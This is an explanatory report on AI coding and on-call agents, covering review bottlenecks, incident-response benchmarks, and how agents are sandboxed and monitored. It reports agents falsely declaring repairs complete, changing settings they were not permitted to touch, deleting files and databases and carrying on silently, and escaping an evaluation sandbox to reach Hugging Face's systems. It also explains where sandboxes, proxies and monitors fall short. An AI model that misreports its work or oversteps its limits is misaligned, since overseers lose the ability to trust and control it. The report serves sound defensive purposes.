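If a team has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week, each change takes two weeks. If agents let the team work on 40 at once and it still finishes 10 a week, each change takes four weeks.

CircleCI's numbers may overstate how much unfinished work has grown. In *More code, less delivery*, Bowley criticises an earlier CircleCI report for counting activity on feature branches as throughput, since only work on the main code gets delivered. Branch activity is also an imperfect measure of unfinished work, because an agent that runs the pipeline ten times while fixing one change is counted ten times.

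### Whether AI amplifies what a team already has

DORA, the Google research programme whose delivery measures many teams use, relies on surveys rather than data from teams' systems. In its 2024 survey, a 25-point rise in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-generierter Code verschiebt den Aufwand vom Schreiben zum Prüfen* reports that in 2025 the association with throughput turned positive for the first time, but the one with stability stayed negative.

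Tools may have improved between the surveys, or teams may have learned to use them. DORA also measured the outcomes differently in 2025, as its lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget, so the size of the shift is uncertain. He described the improvement as real but not huge. DORA had not yet published its next annual report around September 2026, so its surveys don't yet cover the much more capable agents that companies now use.

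*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) concludes from nearly 5,000 responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative research that AI amplifies the strengths of good organisations and the faults of struggling ones. Extra code soon becomes extra releases at a company with quick, reliable tests and small changes, but it leads to a longer review queue and more failures at one with unreliable tests and a single overworked reviewer.

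A survey like this can show that people who use more AI also report faster and less stable delivery, but not that AI caused the speed or the instability. A company's ambition, for example, might lead it to adopt AI early, release often and break things often. The amplifier claim also requires evidence that AI affects strong and weak teams differently, because strong teams would be ahead even if AI did nothing.

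Faros disputes the claim. In its data, organisations with good engineering practices before AI deteriorated like the rest, and it argues that surveys miss this because developers feel productive long before the consequences reach them. However, Faros reports percentage changes. If a strong team goes from one incident a month to three and a weak team goes from 10 to 30, incidents have tripled for both, but the strong team is still much better off. Good practices could therefore be worth having even if Faros is right, although its data contradict the hope that these practices prevent the decline.

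CircleCI's figures on speed fit DORA's view better. In August, the busiest 5% of projects ran their main pipelines 10.4 times as often as the median project, up from 9.1 times in the previous quarter.

### Agents' changes compared with people's

Comparisons within the same projects are better evidence of code quality. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 489 popular Python projects up to November 2025, including 9,428 pull requests by five agents. Maintainers merged about 77% of the agents' pull requests and about 85% of people's. After adjustment for differences between projects, the chance that an agent's pull request was merged ranged from 43% for Devin to 84% for Claude Code.

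Agents did best on narrow, well-defined tasks such as documentation, dependencies and build settings. They did worse on work that needed more context, such as connecting an application to a language model. As projects gained experience with agents, they didn't become significantly more likely to accept the agents' changes.

People's merge rate is almost the same as in LinearB's larger data set, but agents' is far higher, at 77% compared with 33% in LinearB's data. LinearB may classify changes differently, but the gap suggests that acceptance depends heavily on the project and on whether anyone there wanted the change. Changes by Codex and GitHub Copilot also merged faster than people's, and no agent's took significantly longer. This is compatible with the long waits LinearB reported, because Mazloomzadeh and colleagues timed only merged changes.

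The researchers took 2,275 merged changes by agents and 2,275 by people, from the same projects and periods, and checked which had introduced bugs that were found later. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

All of these changes had passed review, though, so the result reflects the work of both agents and reviewers. Maintainers had already rejected nearly a quarter of the agents' changes and corrected some of the rest, so a company that stops reviewing can't expect the same bug rate. One maintainer told Devin not to edit a file at all, then had to repeat the instruction because Devin had not fully undone its edits. Changes by Devin, Copilot and Cursor drew more comments than changes by people, while Codex's drew fewer. The agents may also have had easier tasks than the people.

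Experiments that randomly assign developers to work with or without AI would give stronger evidence, but they have become harder to run. O'Reilly reports that METR, the evaluation group, can no longer get the most enthusiastic users to work without AI. The developers who still agree to take part may be those who gain least from AI.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

If people can't review all the code, agents can review some of it. By March 2026, agents reviewed a quarter of the pull requests in Faros's data. LinearB found that changes with an AI review merged more often than any other kind, at a rate up to five percentage points above the average. But LinearB sells AI review, and the teams that use it may be better organised anyway. A higher merge rate also doesn't prove that the code is better, because the AI review may have just reassured people rather than prompted authors to fix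 real faults.

Faros tested AI review on 28 of its own changes that people had already approved and merged, and reports that the AI raised critical findings in every one. Some of these were presumably real problems that the human reviewers had missed. But a reviewer that flags every change doesn't help a team decide which ones to hold back, and the result means little unless we know how many of the findings were correct.

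Suppose five of 100 changes contain a serious fault, and an AI reviewer flags four of those five along with 19 changes that are fine. Engineers then have to investigate 23 warnings, about one in six of them real, and one fault still gets through.

AI reviewers miss faults, as Anthropic's did with the Claude Code bug of March 2026. A team can estimate how often its AI reviewer does so by running it on old changes, including some that later caused incidents, and counting the faults it finds and the false alarms it raises. The reviewer must not have access to the later fixes, or the test will be too easy.

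### How teams can shorten the queue

The queue model helps compare remedies because small reductions in load make a big difference when reviewers are nearly at capacity. The examples below return to the photograph company, which can do at most 20 reviews a week.

**Smaller changes.** If the company splits each of its 19 weekly changes in two, and each half takes half as long to read, 38 changes arrive each week and reviewers can handle 40. The average time to get through review falls from a week to half a week. The real gain would be smaller, since a reviewer has to work out the context twice. Faros recommends writing size limits into agents' instructions and requiring each change to work in production on its own. Reviewers also seem to give up on very large changes. *Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%* (2026), from CodePulse, which sells review analytics,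 reports that 90% of public changes over 1,000 lines had no formal review in 2025. The share inside companies is probably lower, since many public projects have only one developer.

A team can make the engineer who gives an agent a task the named owner of the resulting pull request. The owner can read the change before asking a colleague to review it, answer comments, and close the pull request if nobody needs it any more. This would address the neglect that LinearB describes, although LinearB's data don't test it. A team can also limit how many agent changes each owner may have open. The remaining tasks still have to wait, but their code hasn't been written yet, so it can't go out of date as the main code changes.

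**Review by risk.** Faros proposes that people review changes to security, critical systems and customer-facing services, that agents review low-risk changes, and that no change merges without one or the other. If an AI reviewer takes five of the 19 weekly changes, the time for the other 14 drops from 40 working hours to less than seven. But teams can misjudge which changes are low-risk. A one-line change to a memory setting looks trivial but can take down a service, so teams should sort changes by what they affect as well as by length. Amazon reportedly introduced senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, which also adds scrutiny but gives more work to the reviewers who are hardest to replace.

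Stronger tests before review can shorten the queue, because a change that comes back for another review takes up another place in it. If 15 new changes arrive each week and a quarter of all reviews lead to another round, reviewers have 15 / (1 − 0.25) = 20 reviews a week, the most they can handle. If better tests cut the returns to one in ten, they have 16.7 reviews a week, and each round takes about 12 working hours. Faros recommends that agents pass tests and automatic quality checks before they open a pull request. When the same agent wrote the code and the tests, both may rest on the same misunderstanding of the task, so a reviewer who is short of time could start by reading the tests' expected results.

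## Can agents take over on-call work?

Agents can do much of the investigating in on-call work, but they still make too many mistakes to repair important live systems unsupervised. In an October 2026 test, the best model repaired 64.3% of the failures. Agents often declared a repair complete while the service was still failing.

### Five steps from alert to recovery

The table applies the five steps of on-call work to the photograph company, whose picture servers ran out of memory at 2 a.m.

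| Step | What an agent needs | What a wrong answer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Live measurements and sensible alert limits | Customers notice the failure first, or an engineer wakes up for nothing |
| Sort the alerts | A map of which services depend on which | One fault looks like two, or a minor alert hides a serious one |
| Find the cause | Logs, settings and a list of recent releases | Engineers lose time or repair the wrong thing |
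| Act | Permission to change the system, and knowledge of which repair fits the fault | The outage gets longer or data disappears |
| Confirm recovery | Measurements under real traffic, over enough time | The alert closes while uploads still fail |

An agent needs only read access for the first three steps. Its mistakes in those steps mostly waste time, provided a person checks the diagnosis before acting on it. A bad repair, however, changes the live system, and a false report of recovery leads people to stop looking for the fault.

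### Ninety staged failures

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 failures in running systems. "SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, a common name for this kind of operations work. For each failure, the test software starts an application with simulated customers and breaks something, such as a network setting or a disk. The agent can read logs and measurements, and run commands in Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers.

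The agent first submits a written diagnosis. A language model grades it by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diagnosis names the component where the fault began. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the grader agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. The agent then repairs the system, and in most cases a program checks that the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

The first figure in each table cell comes from runs without disturbances. The second comes from runs with brief, unrelated ones, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. Stratus is an agent built for operations work, and the other two are coding agents.

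| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Agents often blamed the first plausible fault they noticed. In one case, the front end of a web shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus blamed a low memory limit in another service, but raising that limit did not fix the shop.

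Agents did worst on 13 failures of kinds missing from earlier tests, such as faulty hardware and interacting faults. Without distractions, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 28.2% of these, compared with 60.8% of the 34 failures taken from older tests. In nine runs with a failing disk, no agent identified the disk as the cause.

In SREGym, a correct diagnosis led to a successful repair 68% to 89% of the time. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between diagnosis and repair in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, where they asked for repair plans for 302 recorded failures. Even when a method had identified the right service and type of fault, it chose an invalid repair in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases. For example, it might correctly identify that a service can't look up network addresses but then restart the service, which doesn't fix the lookup. The agents in SREGym could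 see the effect of a repair and try again, which probably explains much of the difference.

### When faults overlap

SREGym presents one failure scenario at a time and tells the agent that there is something to fix, which is more orderly than a real shift. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of an application for about 90 minutes and introduced around 60 faults in the first hour, with about six active at once on average. Some were bugs in new releases that had passed their tests, so an agent could return to the old version or write a fix.

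The test software ran each agent every two minutes, for at most 110 seconds each time. Nobody told the agent when a fault began, so it had to infer this from the alerts.

The highest-scoring agent linked 77.5% of the faults to the right alerts and correctly located 49.1%, but it repaired only 1.7% while they were active. No agent repaired more than 2.3%, and a fixed-rule script with no AI model repaired 2.4%.

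When agents acted, they usually changed the right service but chose a fix that didn't work. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service, then tried two setting changes that didn't help and a patch that the safety rules blocked. It restored the previous version only two minutes before the test removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect.

Agents seem to repair a much smaller share of faults when a run has more of them. One simple agent repaired 50% of the faults in runs with five, 18% in runs with ten and 0.6% in runs with about 60. But each fault in the short runs stayed in place until the end, while faults in the long runs disappeared after four to twelve minutes, so some of the decline may be due to slow repairs rather than confusion.

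The 2.4% result shows that an agent's score on single failures can't predict how well it will handle several at once. It doesn't indicate how well agents would do on an ordinary night on call, because Tian and colleagues used two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and introduced a new fault every minute, which an engineer would also struggle with.

### Scores for newer models

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 20 failures, each with a one-hour limit. Its definition of success was stricter than a cleared alert. The service had to stay healthy under traffic for three minutes after the agent finished, the repair had to survive a restart or a repeat of whatever caused the fault, and the agent had to leave everything outside its task alone.

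The table shows seven of the models, with results averaged over every available level of reasoning effort.

| Model | Failures repaired | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | $3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | $3.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | $2.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | $2.30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | $1.97 |

The jump from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that agents are getting better at this quickly. More reasoning helped much less. Among eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the success rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

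Diagnosis scores have risen too. On ITBench-AA, a test that uses recorded evidence, the best score was 47% when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched it in May. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 56.2% on a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard. But progress is uneven. In Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench*, where models reconstruct how a failure spread, GPT-6 Astra leads with 0.726, while Claude Opus 5.5 (0.643) is barely ahead of the much older GPT-5.4 (0.632).

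Comparisons with people are rare. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. Incident-Arena reports no human scores, so its 64.3% can't be compared with what a good engineer would achieve on the same failures.

### Whether agents call for help or make matters worse

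Tane's plan for on-call agents assumes that they will call a person when they can't fix a fault. Hochstein expects them to first try repairs that make things worse. SREGym, SRE-Marathon and Incident-Arena can't test Tane's assumption directly, because they grade diagnosis and repair, and agents gain nothing by asking for help. But Incident-Arena records whether agents recognised that a repair was unfinished.

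Agents often declared a repair complete when it was not. On tasks with several faults, they made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts and declared 549 of those complete. Only 15 of the 595 passed. In 756 of the 1,948 failures across all tasks, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal range. An agent that has declared its repair complete has no reason to call anyone, so a team that follows Tane's plan needs another way to notice a failed repair.

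Hochstein's prediction has partial support. In 448 of the failures (23%), the agent had changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change, most often in a different part of the system from the fault. Agents also sometimes spoiled good repairs. Agents that made every necessary change and then left the system alone passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept changing things. These figures don't show how much bad changes prolonged outages.

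To estimate how agents affected users, Tian and colleagues compared failed and slow requests with a run in which nobody intervened. With Kimi K2.5, five of nine agents left users worse off than doing nothing would have, one of them by 50%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, by less than 1%.

The comparison is rough, however. One agent never changed anything but still did 7% better than no action, which can only be chance. Another did 24% worse after just five actions in three runs, so either one of those actions was very harmful or results vary a lot between runs.

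Repeated attempts can also help. In SREGym, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 62% of the failures it had misdiagnosed, making an average of 3.8 attempts per failure. Stratus can undo one attempt before trying another, so failed repairs are less likely to accumulate. To test Hochstein's worry, researchers would still need to measure how long an engineer takes to restore a system after an agent has tried and failed.

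Monitoring software can call a person automatically, so that the call doesn't depend on the agent. In Incident-Arena, half of the agents that made a correct change made their first correct one within 3.3 minutes, and three-quarters did so within 7.7 minutes. If the service is still failing after ten minutes, the software could call an engineer and stop the agent from making further changes. By then, most agents that were going to find the repair would have started on it.

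### What companies report

Companies mainly report faster investigations rather than repairs made without a person. On the product page for Datadog's *Bits Investigation*, an engineer at the energy company Energisa credits the agent with finding accurate root causes in under four minutes. Datadog chose the quotation, which includes no count of wrong answers.

Krafton, which makes the game PUBG, cut its average repair time from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. In TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, Krafton engineer Junghun Kim credits the company's incident-response platform, "not some sort of AI magic". Krafton's agents help find causes and draft reports. They don't repair systems on their own, because Kim thinks they can still misjudge an incident and do something hard to reverse.

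The cloud providers AWS and Microsoft also sell on-call agents, called AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent. SREGym, SRE-Marathon and Incident-Arena did not test either of them.

Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026), 62% frequently rely on agents to work out why a system failed, but more than half can't measure whether the agents are right. Most said agents help them notice problems sooner, but 14% said recovery had become slower. Engineers call the time they spend checking an agent's reasoning a "verification tax".

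A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose an engineer needs 25 minutes to find a cause alone. An agent takes four minutes, and the engineer takes ten to check its answer. If the answer is wrong, the engineer starts again. With an error rate of e, the average time in minutes is

T = 4 + 10 + 25e

If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, T is 19 minutes, so the agent saves six minutes. If it is wrong 44% of the time, the agent saves no time. Claude Code got 37% of its diagnoses wrong in SREGym's runs with distractions, and at that rate it would save less than two minutes. The engineer could skip the check, but would then sometimes repair the wrong thing.

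### How much authority organisations grant

Most organisations still want a person involved, although surveys measure this in different ways. PagerDuty, which sells on-call software, commissioned a survey of 1,000 business leaders, IT decision-makers and senior developers in seven markets (PagerDuty, 2026). The survey ran in December 2025, according to @IT's *「AIには期待、でも導入は渋りがち」な日本企業* (2026).

In PagerDuty's *Announcing the 2026 State of AI-First Operations Report* (2026), 44% of organisations require human involvement when AI repairs systems that customers use, 43% when it coordinates a response across teams, and 42% when it tells customers and others about an incident. Only 59% of organisations were actively using AI in operations, so the 56% that don't require human involvement in repairs do not necessarily let AI make them alone.

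Companies were more cautious in other surveys. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without a person's approval. The specialists who run the systems favoured supervision more than their leaders did. In Dynatrace's *New Global Report Finds Enterprises Hitting Agentic AI Inflection Point*, 919 senior leaders reported that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. Among their organisations, only 13% used fully autonomous agents exclusively, while 64% used both fully autonomous and supervised agents. That survey covers agents in every department, not just operations.

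### A sensible order of trust

Teams can extend an agent's authority in four stages, and the evidence above suggests what to check before each one.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What to check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read logs and post a diagnosis | Its diagnoses match what engineers later establish |
| Propose | Write the exact repair for an engineer to run | Engineers rarely have to correct it, and the repairs last |
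| Act reversibly | Carry out listed repairs that staff can undo | It stays within the list and stops when a repair fails |
| Act freely | Choose any repair its permissions allow | Not applicable |

A team should grant these stages for each type of repair, not for the agent as a whole. The photograph company might let its agent add a server at night but only propose a change to the firewall. The team also has to check that actions it considers reversible really are. Returning to an earlier version of the software can cause further problems if the update also changed a database, according to Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute, dar poate crea probleme*.

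The checks need more cases than most teams see. If an agent makes no harmful proposals in n independent cases, its true rate of harmful proposals could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 60 cases, that limit is 5%. Krafton had 24 incidents between January and early June 2026, and at that pace, 60 would take more than a year. A team can collect cases sooner by replaying old incidents in staging, but the replays won't include faults the team hasn't had before.

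Few teams have grounds for the fourth stage, letting agents act freely, on systems customers depend on. Even the best model in Incident-Arena failed more than a third of the time, and agents were poor at judging when they had finished, which makes those failures harder to notice. The fourth stage makes more sense in a test environment, or on a service that staff can rebuild from scratch.

### Keeping engineers in practice

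If agents handle the routine alerts, engineers will mostly see the hard ones, and they will have had less of the practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed. Drills can replace some of that practice. For example, one engineer breaks something in a staging copy, and another has to find and repair the fault without an agent. Engineers could also practise on the failures in SREGym, which is open source and can run on ordinary hardware. The failing disk and the interacting faults would be especially useful, because agents do badly on them.

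A drill can also start halfway through an incident, after the agent has made two failed repairs, so that the engineer has to take over from its notes. Timing several of these drills would show whether agents' failed repairs make a system harder to fix, at least on that team. The team could also schedule an occasional shift without agents, starting with a service that has few incidents.

A handover note helps only if the next person can act on it. If the photograph company's agent hands over at 2:10, its note should give:

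- which uploads are failing, and since when
- every change the agent made, with its time, its effect and the command that undoes it
- the causes it ruled out and the evidence for each
- whether the agent can still change anything

Agents can write much of the on-call documentation from the logs. Krafton uses them to draft its weekly on-call handovers and post-incident reports. PagerDuty sells an agent called Scribes that documents an incident as it happens. In ITPro's *‘This is a massive change’*, PagerDuty vice-president Arnaud Lagarde advises customers to install Scribes first, because people record very little when they have to do it by hand.

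An agent that misread a failure will probably repeat its mistake in the incident report. Engineers also learn by working out what happened, and they lose that chance if they only approve a finished report. A reasonable division is for the agent to compile the timeline and an engineer to write the explanation of the cause.

PagerDuty found that 51% of organisations plan to hire or retrain people for AI-driven incident work. Training people to use agents won't by itself preserve their ability to work without them, so teams need to schedule separate drills for that.

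## How agents are isolated and monitored, and where this fails

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, and monitoring lets a team see what it does within those limits. Neither depends on the agent following instructions. In 56 of the 290 damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents ignored instructions or lost track of them. Every form of isolation still leaves something exposed, often the project the agent is working on, and an alert doesn't protect anything until someone acts on it.

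### Limits set by the operating system

A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach. In the lightest kind, which developers use on their own laptops, the operating system applies the limits to each command and to every program the command starts. If a build script tries to change a file outside the project, the write fails even if the command looked harmless. A filter that only reads the command's text is weaker, because a command that deletes a file can be written in many ways. Such filters contributed to 52 of the 290 reports.

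The table compares two coding agents, using documentation from Anthropic as of October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June.

| Default | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until someone turns it on | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders |
| Network access from the sandbox | New destinations normally need approval | Off |
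| Windows without its Linux layer | No sandbox | Has its own sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, and MCP servers on a developer's laptop run with that developer's full access. Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless the team blocks access. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, unless an administrator has set it to refuse to start.

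The sandbox also gets in the way of ordinary work. Docker (which builds and runs containers), most database clients and plain SSH (which logs in to other machines) don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Terraform can fail there on a Mac. A developer can exempt such a tool, but it then runs with full access. In 41 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. For example, it blocked test suites and builds but let the agent delete the project. Repeated offers to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox push users to turn it off.

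### Containers and small virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and networks. If the whole agent runs inside the container, these limits also apply to its file tools and MCP servers. The agent can't see the rest of the laptop, but it can use anything the team has put in the container. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with its own sandbox switched off, a malicious project could steal everything inside, including Codex's login.

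Containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. They also cause trouble when the agent's task is to build containers. The easy solution is to connect the agent to the laptop's own copy of Docker, but this would give the agent full access to the developer's environment.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, solves both problems by running its own kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each agent its own microVM with a separate copy of Docker inside. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, written by engineers who are testing the product, calls this a materially stronger boundary than a container, because an agent would first have to break the hardware-enforced separation between machines to escape. The university has not adopted the product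 as a standard.

Even a microVM can't protect a project folder that it shares with the laptop. The agent might add a command to a build file, and the command would run on the laptop itself when the developer next builds the project. Docker advises developers to treat files from a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. In a stricter mode, the agent works on a private copy and the developer fetches its changes. This adds a step but prevents the agent from editing the original folder. The agent can still read that folder, including any passwords stored in it.

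The right type of isolation depends on how closely someone is watching the agent. Anthropic considers its shell sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends isolating the whole agent. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers who build their own agents to use isolated machines and to separate users who must not share data. But a company can't rely on the agent to enforce this isolation. Claude Code can enforce its built-in sandbox across an organisation, but it will run outside an approved container unless the company's device-management software prevents that.

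### Permitted destinations and hidden credentials

An agent with network access can send data to the wrong place, perhaps because it followed malicious instructions on a web page. To prevent this, a team can route the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of allowed ones. Requests to any other destination fail or wait for approval.

The list can't control what happens at a permitted site. Claude Code's proxy checks the site's name but by default doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, and Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as github.com makes it possible to leak data. A short list also interrupts work whenever a project needs a package from a new site. The Cambridge engineers start with common development services and keep each project's additions in a file beside the code, so colleagues see new sites in review and exceptions don't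 accumulate unnoticed on one person's laptop.

Credentials need separate protection, because an agent that can read a key can copy it into a log or send it elsewhere. In Claude Code, a team can hide a key as follows:

1. The team lists the key and the sites that may receive it.
2. Sandboxed commands see a meaningless placeholder where the key should be.
3. A command sends a request containing the placeholder.
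4. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks the destination and substitutes the real key.

Docker's proxy does something similar for the keys agents use to reach AI models. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available only while it installs the project's software, then removes them before the agent starts, so the agent can't use them during its task.

Hiding a key prevents theft but not misuse. If the key can be used to delete a database, a request through the proxy can delete it too. Programs in Docker's microVMs can also use the developer's SSH keys by default, though they can't read them. The method works only for credentials somebody has listed. PocketOS's agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files that would have covered such a token.

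Some tools stop working when a team hides their keys. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks a hidden credential file completely, so any program that logs in with that file fails. Some uploads to AWS also fail, because their signatures depend on the real key and the proxy can't recompute them.

### File systems that can undo an agent's work

None of these layers protects the files an agent is supposed to edit. In the 207 reports where Zhong and colleagues found actual harm or a demonstrated attack, agents overwrote files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully reverse. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

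Git, the version-control program most developers use, recovers only some of this. It doesn't track files outside the project or files the team has set it to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It works at a lower level, where no command can avoid it. After each command, it saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the result looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else, but it can't accept its own changes.

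In the researchers' 11 tests with hidden damage, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten without YoloFS and missed it in three with YoloFS. In one of those three, a release script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. The user would have had to notice the deletion in the final review.

On routine tasks, YoloFS cut Claude Code's prompts from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex also averaged 0.4 with its ordinary sandbox, so a team doesn't need a new file system just to reduce prompts.

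YoloFS caused little slowdown. Reading and writing a large file ran within 2% of normal Linux speed. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, accepting more than 100,000 changed files took an extra 3.5 seconds. The same work ran 18% slower with OverlayFS, an existing Linux feature that can also hold changes separately, than with YoloFS.

The 11 test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. A user who has to check thousands of changes after a long session may well approve them without reading them. YoloFS also runs only on Linux. It protects only files, so it wouldn't have saved the Replit or PocketOS databases, which agents deleted on remote systems.

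### What a team records about its agents

Ordinary security logs show that a program started, a file changed or a connection failed. They rarely show why, which is what an investigator most needs to know about an agent. OpenAI (2026) describes how its security team adds records from Codex to these logs. The records cover the user's request, each decision to allow or refuse an action, its result, MCP server use, and the connections that the network proxy allowed or blocked.

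The company also forces employees to log in to Codex through its own workspace, so each log entry can be traced to a person's account even when many agents are running. An agent that runs unattended, such as one on call at night, needs an identity and a named owner so that its actions can also be traced to a person.

Codex sends these logs only if a team turns them on, and by default they contain the length of each request but not its text. OpenAI's documentation advises against logging the text unless company policy allows it, because requests can include source code and sensitive data. OpenAI logs the text of its own staff's requests. Without the text, an investigator can see that someone instructed the agent but not whether they asked for the action that set off the alarm.

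The records are also useful when there is no incident. OpenAI's staff use them to check how often the sandbox blocks or interrupts work, and adjust the limits. A platform team that sees 50 blocked requests a day to the same package site, for example, can review the site once and allow it before developers start looking for ways around the sandbox.

### Alarms built for people

Normal agent activity can look like a break-in. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security software company Sophos, examined seven days of data from Windows machines and found that coding agents were setting off rules written to catch human intruders. The actions included decrypting passwords saved in a browser, listing the contents of Windows' credential store and adding files to the startup folder, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers*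 (2026). Vaughan's *When Your Agent Looks Like an Attacker* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads a browser cookie to log in to a service.

Sophos counted machines rather than alerts so that one machine with many alerts couldn't distort the result. It calls the findings preliminary and says the shift is still small.

Switching off alerts for trusted agents would be a mistake. Elastic, another security vendor, describes a case in which commands started by Claude Code opened a tunnel from a Mac to the internet and installed a program that would keep running. Claude Code is a legitimate product, but security teams normally treat such actions as serious. Switching off the alerts would also help an attacker who tricks an agent with a malicious file.

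The Hacker News suggests narrower exceptions. A rule can exempt a known agent when it works in its usual folder or downloads from a reputable site, but the rule should still apply when the agent tries to read stored credentials, even if it runs under a trusted employee's account.

Agent logs can reduce the work of investigating the remaining alerts. At OpenAI, a separate AI agent reads the Codex records behind an alert and compares the action with the original request. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or something that needs a response. OpenAI doesn't report how often the analysis is wrong.

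Suppose agents at a large company set off 30 credential alerts a day, and each takes 15 minutes to investigate. That takes one person seven and a half hours, a whole working day. If that person can use the agent logs to resolve 25 of the alerts in two minutes each, the total falls to just over two hours. The other five then get proper attention, which they probably wouldn't at the end of a day of false alarms.

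Other alerts matter when they form a pattern across several sessions. One blocked connection usually means an entry is missing from the allowlist, but several agents probing the same blocked system or using the same credential deserve a closer look. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends collecting logs in one place to make such patterns visible. It also advises companies to define in advance when odd behaviour becomes an incident, for example when an agent scans a network, gains unauthorised access or tries to get around a control.

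### When warnings did not stop a run

In July 2026, agents under evaluation left their isolated environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. People at OpenAI had received warnings for weeks beforehand, but nobody put the warnings together and stopped the work.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents breaking their isolation rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand the significance of what the first team had seen.

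OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight to recognise this kind of behaviour. Jake Williams, an IANS expert, called the failure to add monitoring after the earlier warnings "nothing short of negligence".

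Security specialists disagree about whether the sandbox failed in the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident. OpenAI described its test setting in July as "a highly isolated environment" and said in August that it had tested and validated the sandbox, which agents got past by using previously unknown flaws. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, the consultant Jen Waltz says that the sandbox "worked exactly as designed" and the environment around it failed. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, saw "a sandbox with a hole" that apparently nobody was monitoring.

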